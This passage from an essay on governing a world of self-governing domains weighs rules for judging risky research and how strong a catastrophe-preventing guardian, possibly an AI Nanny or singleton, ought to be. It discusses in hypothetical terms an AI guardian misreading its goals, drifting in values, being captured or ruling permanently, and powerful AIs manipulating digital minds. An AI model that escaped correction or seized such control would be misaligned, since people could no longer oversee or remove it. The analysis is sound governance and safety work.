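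*Compensation* permits the project only if the price is low enough. Paying afterwards wouldn't work, because the dead can't collect. Even if their heirs could, $1 million for each of the billion people would come to $1 quadrillion, several times what the whole world produces in a year. The domain could instead pay everyone beforehand for the risk. At the same $1 million a life, a 1 in 10,000 chance of death costs $100 a person, or $100 billion in total. The project could afford that, since the 200,000 lives it saves are worth $200 billion, but not if the outsiders want $250 each. Nozick says there is no accepted theory of a fair price and that the best way to find one is to let people negotiate. But in a negotiation with a billion people, anyone who holds out for more almost has a veto.

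Nozick also argues that people who forbid a risky activity for their own safety must compensate anyone whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. His example is an epileptic who is forbidden to drive. This person might have driven for a lifetime without hurting anybody, and now has to pay for taxis. But you owe nothing to someone you stop from playing Russian roulette on you, and a town owes nothing to a manufacturer who is barred from using an especially dangerous process but has other ways to make a profit.

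Whether outsiders would owe the domain compensation for a ban depends on how they describe the project. If they call it medicine, which every domain practises, the domain is in the position of the epileptic driver, but if they call it growing plague, its position is closer to that of someone playing Russian roulette. Nozick acknowledges the problem, remarking that even Russian roulette is a more dangerous way of "having fun". He prefers to ask whether the ban leaves people worse off than is normal, and this one presumably would, since 200,000 patients would die. At $1 million a life, the outsiders would owe $200 billion for safety worth $100 billion to them. Nozick thinks that in such a case they won't pay, and that it is right for the ban not to go ahead.

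*Avoiding the worst outcome* means choosing the decision whose worst possible outcome is least bad. A billion people could die if the guardian allows the project, and 200,000 will die if it forbids it, so the rule forbids the project, even if the chance of release is one in ten trillion. The answer also depends on which outcomes are considered. If a ban might provoke a war that killed two billion people, the same rule would allow the project.

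| Rule | Verdict | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Add up lives | Allow | A chance of release above 1 in 5,000 |
| Outsiders' veto | Forbid | The consent of every outsider |
| Payment in advance | Allow, at $100 each | A price above $200 each |
| Avoid the worst outcome | Forbid | A ban that could cause something even worse |

The guardian can't avoid the choice by doing nothing, because the research would then go ahead. The choice would be easier for more dangerous projects. If the chance of release were 1 in 1,000, adding up lives and requiring payment in advance at $1 million a life would both rule out the research. People with very different moral theories can therefore agree about many reckless projects. Their disagreements will mostly be about projects with large benefits and a small chance of catastrophe, which include a great deal of dual-use research.

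### Acts that need a further decision

Nozick has another test that does not depend on the size of the risk. Suppose a country has started the countdown on a new device that has a 20% chance of conquering its neighbour. He thinks the neighbour would be justified in attacking first in self-defence. Now suppose the country is only building up its army, and neutral experts put the chance that it will attack within ten years at the same 20%. He thinks the neighbour would not be justified in attacking first, because somebody in the country would still have to decide to do wrong.

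Under this test, the guardian could stop the virus project, because a leak requires no further decision, and it could stop the mining machines if the cable was unreliable. But it could not take away an arsenal whose owners had made no plans to use it, and it probably could not stop a domain from publishing a pathogen's design. Nozick's comparison is publishing the plans of bank alarm systems, which does no harm unless somebody decides to rob a bank. He leaves open whether anyone may forbid acts that seem to have no purpose except to help wrongdoers, since an eccentric might always have an innocent reason for them.

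Nozick considers the objection that people who have to wait may be too weak to resist later, and replies that making them wait anyway is not absurd. But he is discussing private protection agencies that might grow strong enough to threaten their rivals. Waiting is much harder to defend when the weapon leaves nobody to resist. A guardian that practised prevention would have to set Nozick's test aside for the worst weapons, and so would have to decide which weapons those were.

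Nozick is similarly reluctant to restrain people because of what they might do. In his view the public would have to compensate them, and for someone locked up on a prediction this might require a guarded area with resort hotels and recreational facilities. He uses the example to show supporters of preventive detention what they would have to pay for, not to propose such places, and concludes that there is little room for preventive detention, if any. He might make an exception for people who can't decide otherwise and are in effect "mechanisms now set into operation".

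A dangerous AI is hard to fit into either category. If it is only a mechanism, the guardian may stop it as it would stop a mining machine. If it can make decisions and has interests, it may have a claim to compensation. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively suggest that society may owe something to misaligned AIs that it restricts for public safety. People could save copies of these AIs and benefit them once that was safe.

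### An AI that is loyal to its own domain

Suppose a religious domain builds an AI with exactly the same goals as its citizens, who want everyone in the archipelago to join their religion. The citizens don't object to the AI's goals, but outsiders do. A ban on unaligned AI would have to specify whose objections count. If only the objections of an AI's makers count, the ban doesn't cover this AI, but if anyone's count, it covers almost every AI, because someone will object to nearly any goal.

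As a compromise, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that people should prefer to create minds whose preferences don't conflict strongly with those of the existing population or of other new minds, particularly if the new minds will be powerful. This would keep open the possibility of an arrangement that most could accept. It seems sensible as advice, but as an enforceable rule it would favour whatever people already believed. In an archipelago of slaveholders, for example, it would count against an AI that wanted to free the slaves, because that AI would conflict with everybody else.

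The guardian could instead ignore the AI's religion and ask only whether the AI would use force outside its domain. That avoids one contested judgment, but the guardian would have to predict behaviour that tests can miss. The AI might also convert the archipelago without using force.

### Persuasion, and how a narrow rule widens

In the Archipelago essay reprinted in Slate Star Codex Abridged, Alexander distinguishes two versions of the principle that people may do as they like unless they harm others. The strict version lets the government act only against things like violence and theft, while the loose version also lets it act against complicated indirect harms. A cigarette billboard involves no violence or theft, but if it causes more people to get cancer, Alexander finds it hard to say that it harms nobody. He thinks almost no one except the purest libertarians wants to keep to the strict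 version.

But the loose principle is hard to limit. One person wants to ban gay marriage on the theory that it will spread disease by making homosexuality more accepted. Another wants to ban private schools because some religious ones might raise children who later commit hate crimes. Both say they are preventing harm. Alexander objects that such arguments never end, so a group's freedom comes to depend on winning a dispute about facts. He doesn't claim that the arguments are always wrong.

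A guardian's mandate could widen by similar steps. Suppose it starts with a ban on engineered plagues. It then bans instructions for making them, since someone might follow the instructions. Next it bans a sect that teaches humanity deserves to die, since members might look for instructions, and finally the schools that prepare children to join it. Each step relies on a weaker prediction than the last, but the guardian can defend each one as a way to prevent a plague.

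The strict principle suits border defence, because a machine that crosses the border and consumes a water main has done something much like theft. But while the machine is still in development, nobody outside has lost anything. A guardian that acts at that stage to prevent harm is already relying on a prediction about indirect harm, so it can't simply promise to follow the strict principle.

In Alexander's archipelago, communities can refuse broadcasts they don't want, which would protect them against ordinary missionaries. Bostrom and Shulman worry about much stronger persuasion from powerful AIs, which might be able to talk people into almost anything. If some of those people were digital minds, an attacker could persuade them in a way that starts to resemble hacking, by experimenting on one copy until something worked and then using it on all the others.

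They suggest that people should meet such AIs only through special interfaces, or with a protective AI of their own. They would also restrict the most persuasive systems until better defences exist. Each domain could arrange the interfaces and protective AIs for itself, but restricting the systems would mean controlling the sender, so somebody would have to distinguish an attack from an unusually good argument. Converts and their old neighbours would disagree about whether the converts had recognised the truth or been manipulated. Counting the converts would not settle it, since good arguments change minds too.

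### Suffering that never leaves the domain

If a domain kept a million conscious minds in a computer and tormented them for entertainment, Yudkowsky's Sysop would step in, but a guardian that only prevented harm to other domains would have no reason to.

Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could hold digital minds, including privately owned computers. They compare this to protecting children from abuse, because someone could create, imprison and murder a digital mind without anybody else knowing. The rule might even have to cover an AI's private thoughts, because an AI could imagine a person in such detail that the imagined person was conscious and suffered. Bostrom and Shulman call this "mind crime". To protect privacy, they suggest a digital inspector that would report any crime and then forget what it had seen, much like the monitor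 Watts proposed.

These arguments concern the victims and don't show that the computer threatens outsiders. An archipelago's founders could still accept them. Nozick and Alexander already want the central authority to protect the right to leave, and a mind locked in a computer can't leave. If the mind counts as a person, the guardian could rescue it without a new rule.

But the guardian would then have to decide who counts as a person. Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge considerable disagreement about which systems are conscious and which have moral status. They also think pigs, dogs and crows are more likely than not conscious. If the rule protected every mind that could suffer, the guardian might have to close a neighbouring domain's pig farms as well. The guardian could instead protect only minds like ours, but would then have to decide how similar they must be.

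An enforcer with access to every computer could also use it to enforce other laws. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that if most people lived inside computers, the law might have to reach inside them to regulate minimum wages, gambling, prostitution and drugs. People founded separate domains so that they could live under different laws on subjects like these.

In the 2025 post, Stone lists six requirements for a system of government that could protect a galaxy, and three of them cover "astronomical suffering" as well as disasters. Under these three, the system should know every route to either one, be able to observe any activity that might lead to one, and have the power to stop it.

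Stone's main reason is that being trapped in astronomical suffering is the worst possible outcome, so bad that destroying the whole civilisation might be morally preferable. Preventing the suffering would also remove what Stone considers the most likely motive for causing a disaster. Stone suggests that the system might include a "back door" that would allow a disaster if the system failed to prevent the suffering.

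The claim about the worst outcome is a moral one, and someone could accept it without thinking that the suffering endangers outsiders. The claim about motives does connect the suffering to that danger, but the same reasoning could justify far too much. If a sect threatened to destroy the galaxy unless everyone stopped blaspheming, the guardian would have a reason to suppress blasphemy, and whoever made the most extreme threats would decide what was forbidden. Stopping the people who make the threats would usually be better, but if nobody could reliably do that, removing their motive would be a useful second protection.

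The back door is hard to reconcile with the rest of Stone's plan, which is supposed to prevent a ready means of destroying everyone. Somebody would also have to judge when the suffering was bad enough to use the back door. Stone's argument covers only suffering on an enormous scale, so it does not justify searching every home for one mistreated mind.

### Settling the rules in advance

The archipelago could try to answer as many of these questions as possible beforehand and leave the guardian only to apply the answers.

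#### A fixed list

Its members could write a list of banned technologies. The guardian would then forbid the research if the virus was on the list, without asking why a domain wanted it or how many patients it might save. But whoever wrote the list would already have weighed the outsiders' lives against those of patients in general, perhaps without imagining a case like this one.

The wording would also cause disputes. People could disagree about whether a ban on self-replicating machines covers a mining machine that can copy itself except for one bearing, which must come from a factory. Nozick notes that libertarians who agree about nearly everything still disagree about copyright, and that two protection agencies might fight over it. He says people cite such disagreements about what to enforce as another reason for having a state.

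Inventors will also create dangerous technologies that are not on the list. If every domain must agree to an addition, the one that has just invented a weapon can block it. If a simple majority is enough, 501 domains out of 1,000 can ban something that matters only to the other 499. The domains could instead require 90% approval and let each ban expire after ten years unless they renewed it. This would make abuse less likely, but a new weapon might do its damage before the vote was over.

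#### Limits on capability

A limit on capability forbids any technology above a certain level of power, regardless of who builds it or why. MIRI's draft agreement would limit the number of operations in a training run, and a guardian could also cap each domain's resources. Such a limit treats the missionary AI the same as a weather-forecasting AI of the same power, so the guardian does not have to take a position on religion.

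Somebody still has to choose the limit. A lower one would prevent more disasters but also more cures, so choosing it means making the decision about the virus for thousands of projects at once. The limit also applies regardless of how careful people are, so the guardian would refuse a laboratory with a one in a million chance of a leak just as it would refuse one with a 1 in 100 chance. Exceptions for careful laboratories would be fairer, but they would require the guardian to judge cases one by one again. A numerical limit also needs a unit, and nobody has one for persuasiveness or suffering.

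#### Rules that domains accept beforehand

The guardian would have more legitimacy if it enforced rules that the domains had chosen themselves. Nozick discusses Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let others impose normal risks of death on them in exchange for the right to impose similar risks. Drivers, for example, accept the danger from each other's cars. People can join this "risk pool" without agreeing on what makes a good life.

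A pool of risks is fair only if everybody imposes roughly the same amount of risk. A village that farms by hand gets very little from a pool that includes virus laboratories. Nozick also points out that children who die from these risks never receive the benefit meant to compensate for them. A pool of domains would similarly bind people born later, and perhaps communities that did not yet exist. If a domain refused to join, its machines could still cross the border, so the guardian would have to tolerate the danger or enforce the rules on people who had never accepted them.

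An agreement must also cover cases that its drafters did not foresee. Bostrom and Shulman imagine "treaty bots", AIs built to enforce agreements that depend too much on judgment to work well as legal contracts. Many of these bots would need to be at least as intelligent as a person. If one side knew much more about AI, the less expert side could design the bot and the more expert side could inspect it, which would make a hidden trick less likely. Bostrom and Shulman expect such bots to make more agreements possible, but not necessarily to solve the problem of bargaining over terms.

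They also see a chance to agree on how to settle factual disputes before anyone knows whom the evidence will favour, since each side expects to be right. Domains could use the agreed method to establish that the virus has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping, but the domains would still have to decide whether that was too high.

#### Threats of extinction only

The blogger unifixion argues that the more urgent a common problem is, the narrower the mandate of the body that deals with it should be. In unifixion's example, if activists tried to use the IAEA to promote feminism or gay rights in Iran, the agency would lose its credibility, and Iran would end up with nuclear weapons without becoming feminist. This is a good practical argument for limiting a guardian, because a domain is more likely to admit inspectors who are looking only for weapons. Iran, however, has sometimes refused to admit even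 those inspectors.

unifixion also proposes a test of sincerity. Anyone who wants a global body to control weapons or AI should be willing to abolish an existing central agency, such as the US Social Security Administration. The test is much less convincing, because a person can reasonably think that pensions and pandemics both matter.

The guardian's narrowest mandate would cover only threats to everybody's survival. That would exclude persuasion, suffering and most weapons, but also the virus, because a billion deaths would not be extinction. The research could then go ahead even if a leak was nearly certain. A wider mandate, covering any threat that could destroy a whole domain, would include the virus but also many ordinary weapons.

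The guardian would also have to decide how large a chance of extinction to tolerate. The answer depends on whether it counts people who might live in the future, and philosophers have never agreed about whether people who will never exist have lost anything. Suppose an experiment would save 200,000 lives but has a one in a billion chance of ending humanity. If the guardian counts only the eight billion people now alive, the expected loss is eight lives. If it also counts a quadrillion possible future people, the expected loss is a million.

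People may also disagree about which problems are still urgent. unifixion includes carbon emissions among the examples but says that cheap solar panels have substantially reduced the threat. Many would dispute this, and a guardian with a mandate for emergencies would have to decide who was right.

| Limit on the guardian | What it no longer has to judge | What somebody must still decide |
|---|---|---|
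| Fixed list | The purpose and benefits of each project | What to ban, what the words cover, when to change them |
| Capability limit | Motives and beliefs | Where to set the limit, and whether to allow exceptions |
| Rules accepted beforehand | What its members ought to value | New cases, and what to do about people who never agreed |
| Extinction only | Persuasion, suffering and smaller disasters | How small a chance to tolerate, and whether future people count |

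### Common values and separate ways of life

Under all of these limits, somebody still has to make moral judgments, but those judgments need not amount to a way of life. To ban the virus research, the guardian must hold that outsiders' lives matter and that saving 200,000 patients does not justify a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a billion outsiders. Neither belief implies anything about how people should worship, marry or raise children. A Catholic domain and an atheist one could be subject to the same ban and remain as different as before.

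The ban would still burden some communities much more than others. Farmers who avoid modern technology would hardly notice it, while a domain founded by virologists might lose its main occupation. Nozick argues that unequal effects do not by themselves make a rule biased. If all potential rapists were men, a law against rape would restrict only men, but calling it sexist would be absurd because it has a good justification unrelated to favouring women. By the same reasoning, a ban on the virus is neutral if its purpose is to prevent deaths and there is a good case for it. The virologists could reply that the domains disagree about whether there is a good case.

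A guardian that picks the wrong level of acceptable risk may let a great many people die, but it does not otherwise change how they live. Deciding which minds can suffer could affect farms, kitchens and religious sacrifices, and deciding what counts as improper persuasion could affect every church. Domains that want protection from plagues without a common morality therefore have good reason to let the guardian set the level of risk but not decide the other two questions. They would then have to accept that some domains might be cruel to minds that nobody outside could help. Someone who thinks digital minds could suffer by the billion will find that very hard to accept, while someone who thinks computers can't be conscious won't see a problem.

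## How much power the guardian needs

A guardian could judge every risk correctly and still fail if the domains could ignore it. By the time inspectors decide that the buried cable is unsafe, the mining community may own a million machines, and its engineers could send some against anyone who came to close the mine. Premise 6 of the argument for a guardian is that the enforcer must be stronger than any domain. This is nearly true by definition, since a weaker body could not make the strongest domain obey. It is much harder to say how strong the guardian must be, how long it must stay that strong, and whether the domains would be safe from it.

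### Stone's six requirements

In the 2025 post, Stone lists what a system of government would need in order to prevent every disaster that could destroy a galactic civilisation:

1. It spreads through space ahead of the settlers, or at least with them.
2. Nobody can overthrow, manipulate, sidestep or avoid it.
3. It knows every route to such a disaster or to astronomical suffering.
4. It can observe any activity that might lead there.
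5. It has the power to stop anyone from causing either.
6. It can find emerging alien civilisations and work with them or become part of them, so that it continues to meet the other five requirements.

Stone says the third, fourth and fifth requirements "basically describe God", since a system that met them would be all-knowing and all-powerful. People might therefore have to create one, or at least a superintelligence, before they settle other stars. Stone admits that the plan has "very authoritarian vibes" and hopes that a long period of reflection beforehand would solve the problem of freedom or turn up an alternative.

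The list is so demanding because somebody in any of a galaxy's many star systems could find a gap at any time over billions of years. Domains that share one planet could manage with a less powerful guardian.

| Requirement | On one planet | Across a galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| Spread ahead of settlers | Only to unclaimed land, the seabed and orbit | Yes, or settlers could arm themselves first |
| Impossible to overthrow | Able to defeat any likely alliance | Yes, because losing control of one system could be enough |
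| Know every route | The known ones, with research into others | Yes, including physics that nobody has discovered |
| Observe every relevant activity | Depends on the technology | Yes, in every star system |
| Power to stop anyone | Yes | Yes, and close enough to act in time |
| Deal with aliens | No | Yes, if there are any |

The middle column assumes that the guardian can sometimes fail, because if one domain destroys another, the rest survive and can improve the system. A weapon that could kill everyone on the planet might leave nobody to do so. Against such a weapon, even a planetary guardian would have to meet the second to fifth requirements almost as strictly as a galactic one.

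### Staying ahead of the domains

A guardian that is stronger than every domain today may not be in a century. Suppose it starts *S* times as strong as the strongest domain, and that its strength grows by a fraction *g* each year while the domain's grows by a larger fraction *r*. The domain catches up after

ln *S* / ln((1 + *r*)/(1 + *g*)) years.

If the guardian starts ten times as strong as the domain and grows by 2% a year while the domain grows by 5%, the domain catches up in about 79 years. Starting a hundred times as strong would only double that time.

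The guardian could grow with the domains if each paid it a share of what it produced. With 1,000 equal domains and a levy of 2%, the guardian would have about twenty times the income of any one of them. But if a single domain came to produce half of everything and spent a tenth of that on weapons, it would outspend the guardian by more than two to one. The guardian would have to raise the levy or break up the domain. It would therefore have reason to care how rich a peaceful domain became, and whether two domains wanted to merge.

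Wealth matters less if one invention can decide a war. The guardian must then either make the important inventions first or stop the domains from making them. If it stays ahead through research, the domains are free to advance, but the guardian becomes more dangerous every year. If it holds the domains back, it can stay smaller, but the other benefits of the forbidden inventions are lost. For example, a more capable AI might threaten the guardian but also cure a disease.

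Stone prefers that the governing system start out more powerful than any settlement and stay that way. People could ensure this while everyone still lives around one star, but it becomes much harder once independent settlers have left and their culture has drifted. Stone therefore suggests banning interstellar travel until the system is ready. If a slow ship left in the next few decades, a faster one could probably overtake it and invite the settlers to join, though Stone dislikes the sound of this and notes that the settlers might be able to defend themselves.

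Governments may not want to create such a system in time. In *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, Haqq-Misra (2023) expects spacefaring states to oppose any new organisation with authority over them. He points to the Law of the Sea Convention, which the United States and several other countries never joined, partly because it gave an international authority control over deep-seabed mining. He calls his expectation a working hypothesis, and states might change their minds after a frightening enough accident.

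### Research on forbidden weapons

The guardian has to understand a weapon to recognise one or treat its victims. The consultants who planned international control of atomic energy in 1946 wanted the new authority to do the research on atomic explosives itself. Bostrom mentions a global body that would have every country dismantle its nuclear weapons and might keep its own arsenal in case anybody rebuilt theirs. With such a guardian, the archipelago would still contain at least one extremely dangerous laboratory, run by the guardian itself.

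One laboratory may be much safer than many. If 1,000 domains each run one with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disastrous leak each year, the chance of at least one such leak is about 1% a year. If the guardian closes them and runs a single laboratory with a 1 in 1,000 chance, the risk falls to 0.1%, even though its laboratory is 100 times as dangerous as any of theirs. But if the guardian studies a weapon that no domain would have invented, its research creates a risk where there was none, and it can't know beforehand which weapons those are.

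Such research also creates secrets. In Bostrom's story about an atomic bomb that anyone could make from glass and a battery, the physicist who thinks of it first can't persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them spreads the idea. If the government closed the physics departments, students would wonder why, and some would guess correctly.

A guardian that fully explained a ban might reveal how to build the banned technology. If it explained nothing, the domains would have to trust it. They would find it hard to tell whether it was keeping dangerous instructions secret or hiding its own mistakes. Bostrom quotes Howard Morland, who published secrets of the hydrogen bomb in an American magazine in the late 1970s. Morland argued that letting a few experts declare subjects off-limits helped the nuclear establishment to carry on as usual.

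### Deputies who can act alone

The nearest star is more than four light years from the Sun, so a guardian on Earth would learn of a project there more than four years late, and its order to stop would take just as long to arrive. If a project takes *T* years from its first visible sign to completion, an order from Earth can stop it only if the project is less than *T*/2 light years away and somebody is already there to carry out the order. For a five-year project, the limit is two and a half light years, and no other star is that close to the Sun.

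A guardian of many star systems would therefore need local deputies with authority to act alone. Stone suggests superintelligences that act independently but coordinate with one another. Haqq-Misra also thinks communication delays may make some local decision-making inevitable on interstellar missions. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 lets states visit one another's installations in space, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice, but Haqq-Misra doubts states could send anyone to inspect equipment between the stars.

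A deputy strong enough to defeat the domain it watches is also strong enough to rule it. If each of 1,000 deputies has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of turning against its domain, this will happen about once a century on average. The same arithmetic makes a disaster likely among many fairly safe domains. The other deputies could send help, but it might take decades to arrive. A deputy able to stop people from triggering vacuum decay may also control enough energy to trigger it.

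A guardian may be tempted to delegate even on a single planet, because a missile may land before anyone can reach the people in charge. Bostrom cites Daniel Ellsberg's claim that for much of the Cold War, American officers several levels down the chain of command had authority to launch nuclear weapons. Still more officers had the physical ability to do so. A planetary guardian that had to respond to an attack within minutes might likewise give its most dangerous powers to people the domains had never heard of.

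### The singleton and the AI Nanny

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a supreme agency that nobody can challenge and that has effective control over major features of its territory, including taxes and the division of land. A world government would not count if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth. The definition specifies how strong the authority is but hardly anything about how it governs.

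A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that spread everywhere because its followers gave one another preferential treatment. Bostrom thinks a superintelligent singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing only a few background conditions such as security. He warns against assuming that it would be rigid or keep expanding its powers, as large human bureaucracies tend to. An archipelago could therefore keep nearly all its variety under a singleton. But that variety would depend on the singleton's permission, and Bostrom thinks a singleton might last forever.

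In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposes a more temporary guardian, an AI about as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and would control a huge number of robots. It would keep people safe while they worked out how to create a much greater superintelligence that shared their values. It would have to give up control within 200 years, a figure Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary.

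During those 200 years, the Nanny would fit Bostrom's definition of a singleton, and its mandate would be much wider than preventing disasters. Goertzel wants it to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and to block any technology that would threaten its ability to achieve these goals. It might soon send robots to intervene in a community that refused modern medicine for its children. The Nanny would also have a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence, so it would have to stay ahead of the domains by holding back their development.

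Goertzel gives the Nanny two safeguards. It would avoid doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance, and it would listen to thoughtful people who suggested it had misunderstood its goals. He concedes that it might misunderstand the second instruction as well. The first would do little to protect an unpopular domain with a thousandth of the population, because most people might not oppose what the Nanny did to it.

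Goertzel answers the objection that absolute power corrupts by saying that this is a fact about human psychology, and that an AI built to keep its goals has no reason to become greedy. This is a fair answer about greed, but the Nanny could still do great harm if its designers specified its goals badly or chose goals that suited themselves. According to the entry *Nanny AI* on the website LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that making a Nanny safe would require solving most of the problems it is meant to give people time to solve. Goertzel thinks a Nanny is far easier to build than an AI that keeps its goals while making itself vastly more intelligent.

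When the Nanny expires after 200 years, it must hand the world to "a more intelligent AI", so the domains would get a stronger guardian rather than independence. In a later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, Goertzel also mentions a version that would prevent such a successor for ever.

### When the guardian is the greater danger

A guardian is worth having if it prevents more harm than it causes. Let *p* be the chance of a disaster in the next century without a guardian and *p*′ the chance with one, and let *D* be the harm a disaster would do. Let *q* be the chance that somebody captures the guardian or that it goes badly wrong by itself, and *M* the harm done by the misrule that follows. Even a good guardian has some cost, *C*, in privacy and lost research. The domains gain on balance if

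(*p* − *p*′) × *D* > *q* × *M* + *C*

Suppose the archipelago would otherwise have 10,000 good years ahead, and a guardian would reduce the chance of a disaster from 10% to 1%. Misrule would halve the quality of everyone's life while it lasted. The table shows how high *q* can be before the guardian does more harm than good, leaving out *C* for now.

| Disaster prevented | If misrule lasts 50 years | If misrule is permanent |
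|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | Any chance is acceptable | 18% |
| One domain in 1,000 dies | 3.6% | 0.018% |

When everyone is in danger, the guardian saves an average of 900 years, which is 9% of 10,000. Fifty years of misrule would be as bad as losing 25 good years, so the guardian would be worth having even if such misrule were certain. Permanent misrule would be as bad as losing 5,000 good years, so the guardian would be worth having only if the chance of it were below 18%. If permanent misrule were twice as bad as extinction, as it might be if it involved enormous suffering, that limit would fall to 4.5%.

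The case for a guardian is much weaker if it only protects domains from being destroyed one at a time, because it then saves the equivalent of 0.9 good years for the whole archipelago. If inspections and bans made everyone's life just 1% worse for the century, the loss would be a full good year, and the domains would be better off without a guardian, even an incorruptible one. These numbers are invented, and more frequent disasters would strengthen the case for a guardian. Still, the risk that a neighbour's weapon might destroy one domain does not by itself justify an authority that could enslave all of them.

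The risk of capture also accumulates. If the chance of capture is 0.1% a year and misrule lasts 50 years on average, the archipelago will spend about one year in 21 under a bad guardian. If nobody can ever remove a bad guardian, the archipelago will almost certainly end up under one and stay there.

#### Whether misrule could last

The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that a totalitarian regime could last. He outlined the argument at Econlib (2005) before publishing a chapter on it. The main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last long. Hitler's fell within thirteen years, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives after Mao's. Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky.

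Caplan thinks a totalitarian regime lasts only if its next leaders still believe in it. While free countries exist, the regime must let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously far behind, and what they learn may destroy their faith. A world government would have no rivals to fall behind, so it could keep its future leaders ignorant of any other way to live. Caplan concludes that the great political danger is movement towards world government, and that the great technological danger is anything that helps to solve the problem of succession. An AI guardian might pose both dangers, because it would have no rivals and would not need a successor.

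Bostrom lists other things that limit the damage when one state among many goes bad. Other states may overtake or invade it, its people may leave, and reformers can point to better societies elsewhere. None of this works against a bad singleton. The exit right has the same weakness, since it lets people leave a bad domain but not escape a bad guardian. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* similarly argues that people could not "vote with their feet" against a world government.

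An archipelago would keep some of these protections as long as the guardian stuck to preventing disasters. The guardian's human officials would grow up in hundreds of different societies and could compare them. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately preserve such diversity to reduce the danger. A commenter at Econlib argued that governments already disregard constitutions readily, and would do so even more if their subjects had nowhere else to go. Another replied that a world government would have no foreign enemy, which is the excuse despots usually use for taking extra powers. But a guardian in an archipelago could always justify extra powers by saying that some domain was secretly building a weapon.

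Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, guesses there is a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. According to the overview *Stable totalitarianism*, the path to such a regime involves several unlikely steps, beginning with gaining control of a large part of the world. But a guardian would already have that control. Caplan's estimate also covers futures in which nobody ever builds a guardian, so the chance of lasting misrule once a guardian exists should be higher.

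Stone has similar worries about an enforcer that polices a galaxy. It might become corrupt, its values might drift, or it might cause the disaster it was supposed to prevent. Value drift is especially hard to guard against because it can happen without anyone seizing power. Each generation of officials, or each new version of an AI, could interpret the mandate slightly differently from the last.

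Caplan adds that people tend to underrate inaction, since many problems that seemed intolerable turned out to be less harmful than the cure. Exaggerated fears of doom could lead people to set up a world government that ruins them. His advice is good for problems that get worse slowly, but not for a weapon that could kill everyone the first time somebody uses it.

Bostrom argues against waiting for proof, because a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond, while a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. People could build it early and leave most of it switched off, though he admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", which is a risk even if nobody intends to use the system that way. He also argues that a careful project in calm times might make tyranny less likely, if it replaced a reckless one that frightened governments would otherwise start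 in a crisis.

### Limits on the guardian

The domains could try to keep *q* low, or keep misrule short, by limiting what the guardian may do alone. Most such limits would slow the guardian down. The delay hardly matters against mining machines whose number doubles once a month, but if machines copied themselves every 100 seconds, their number would double 36 times in an hour, and one machine would become nearly 70 billion.

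#### Separate bodies for detection and force

One body could run the monitors while another commanded the troops, so that anyone who captured only one of them would lack either an army or the information to direct it. Bostrom describes a related arrangement for surveillance, "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must give permission before the system operates and each official sees only the information needed for a decision.

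Separating the monitors from the commanders delays the response, because the monitors must pass on a warning and persuade the commanders that it is real. Commanders who insist on seeing the evidence may act too late against anything that spreads within hours. But if they act on the monitors' word alone, whoever controls the monitors can have an innocent domain attacked by inventing a threat.

#### A council

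The guardian could be required to get a council's consent before using force. Suppose the council has five members, each with a 10% chance of being corrupt and, separately, a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency.

If all five members must agree, the chance that they are all corrupt is 1 in 100,000, but in 41% of emergencies at least one is missing and the guardian can't act. If any one member can authorise force, the guardian will almost always be able to act, but there is a 41% chance that at least one member is corrupt and could misuse it. If three of the five must agree, the chance that enough members are corrupt to misuse force and the chance that too many are missing to act are each about 0.9%.

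These figures depend on the members failing independently. According to sources that Bostrom cites, the plotters in the August 1991 coup attempt at one point held all three of the briefcases for controlling the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. Choosing council members from distant domains would make joint failure less likely, but would also make them slower to consult. If a threat allowed only minutes to respond, the council would have to give permission in advance, without judging the particular case.

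#### Appeals

Domains that thought the guardian had made a mistake could appeal to a court. If the guardian's orders had no effect until the court ruled, the mining machines might cross the border before the hearing. If the orders took effect at once, a safe mine might go bankrupt while its owners waited for a ruling.

The guardian could seal the mine immediately and destroy nothing until the court had decided. Waiting for the court gives up very little protection, but only when the danger can be contained in the meantime. To stop an AI that was already copying itself, the guardian might have to wipe thousands of computers within the hour, and a later appeal could bring only compensation.

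A court also needs somebody to make the guardian obey. No single domain can do it, but all of them together might. If there were 1,000 equal domains and the guardian were as strong as 100 of them, it could defeat any likely group of weapon-makers but would still lose to a general revolt. The domains would give up protection against a large bloc that wanted a forbidden weapon, and they might take months to organise against a bad guardian. This arrangement is also incompatible with Stone's second requirement, that nobody can overthrow the system, because then nobody could remove it after it went bad. It would also fail if the guardian's AI were so much better than everyone else's that the domains' greater numbers no longer mattered.

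#### An expiry date

An expiry date that worked would make misrule temporary instead of permanent, which in the earlier comparison makes far more difference than halving the chance of capture. But a captured guardian is the least likely to step down, so the date would have to depend on something the guardian did not control. For example, the domains could supply it with computer chips that stopped working unless the domains renewed them every ten years.

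Ending the guardian's authority also brings back the danger it was preventing. If the guardian cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of at least one disaster in 200 years falls from 87% to 18%. Once its authority ends, the yearly chance returns to 1% unless the domains have developed better defences by then. Someone planning an attack could also prepare quietly and wait for the date the authority expires. Against fast threats, even a short gap between one guardian's authority and the next could be fatal.

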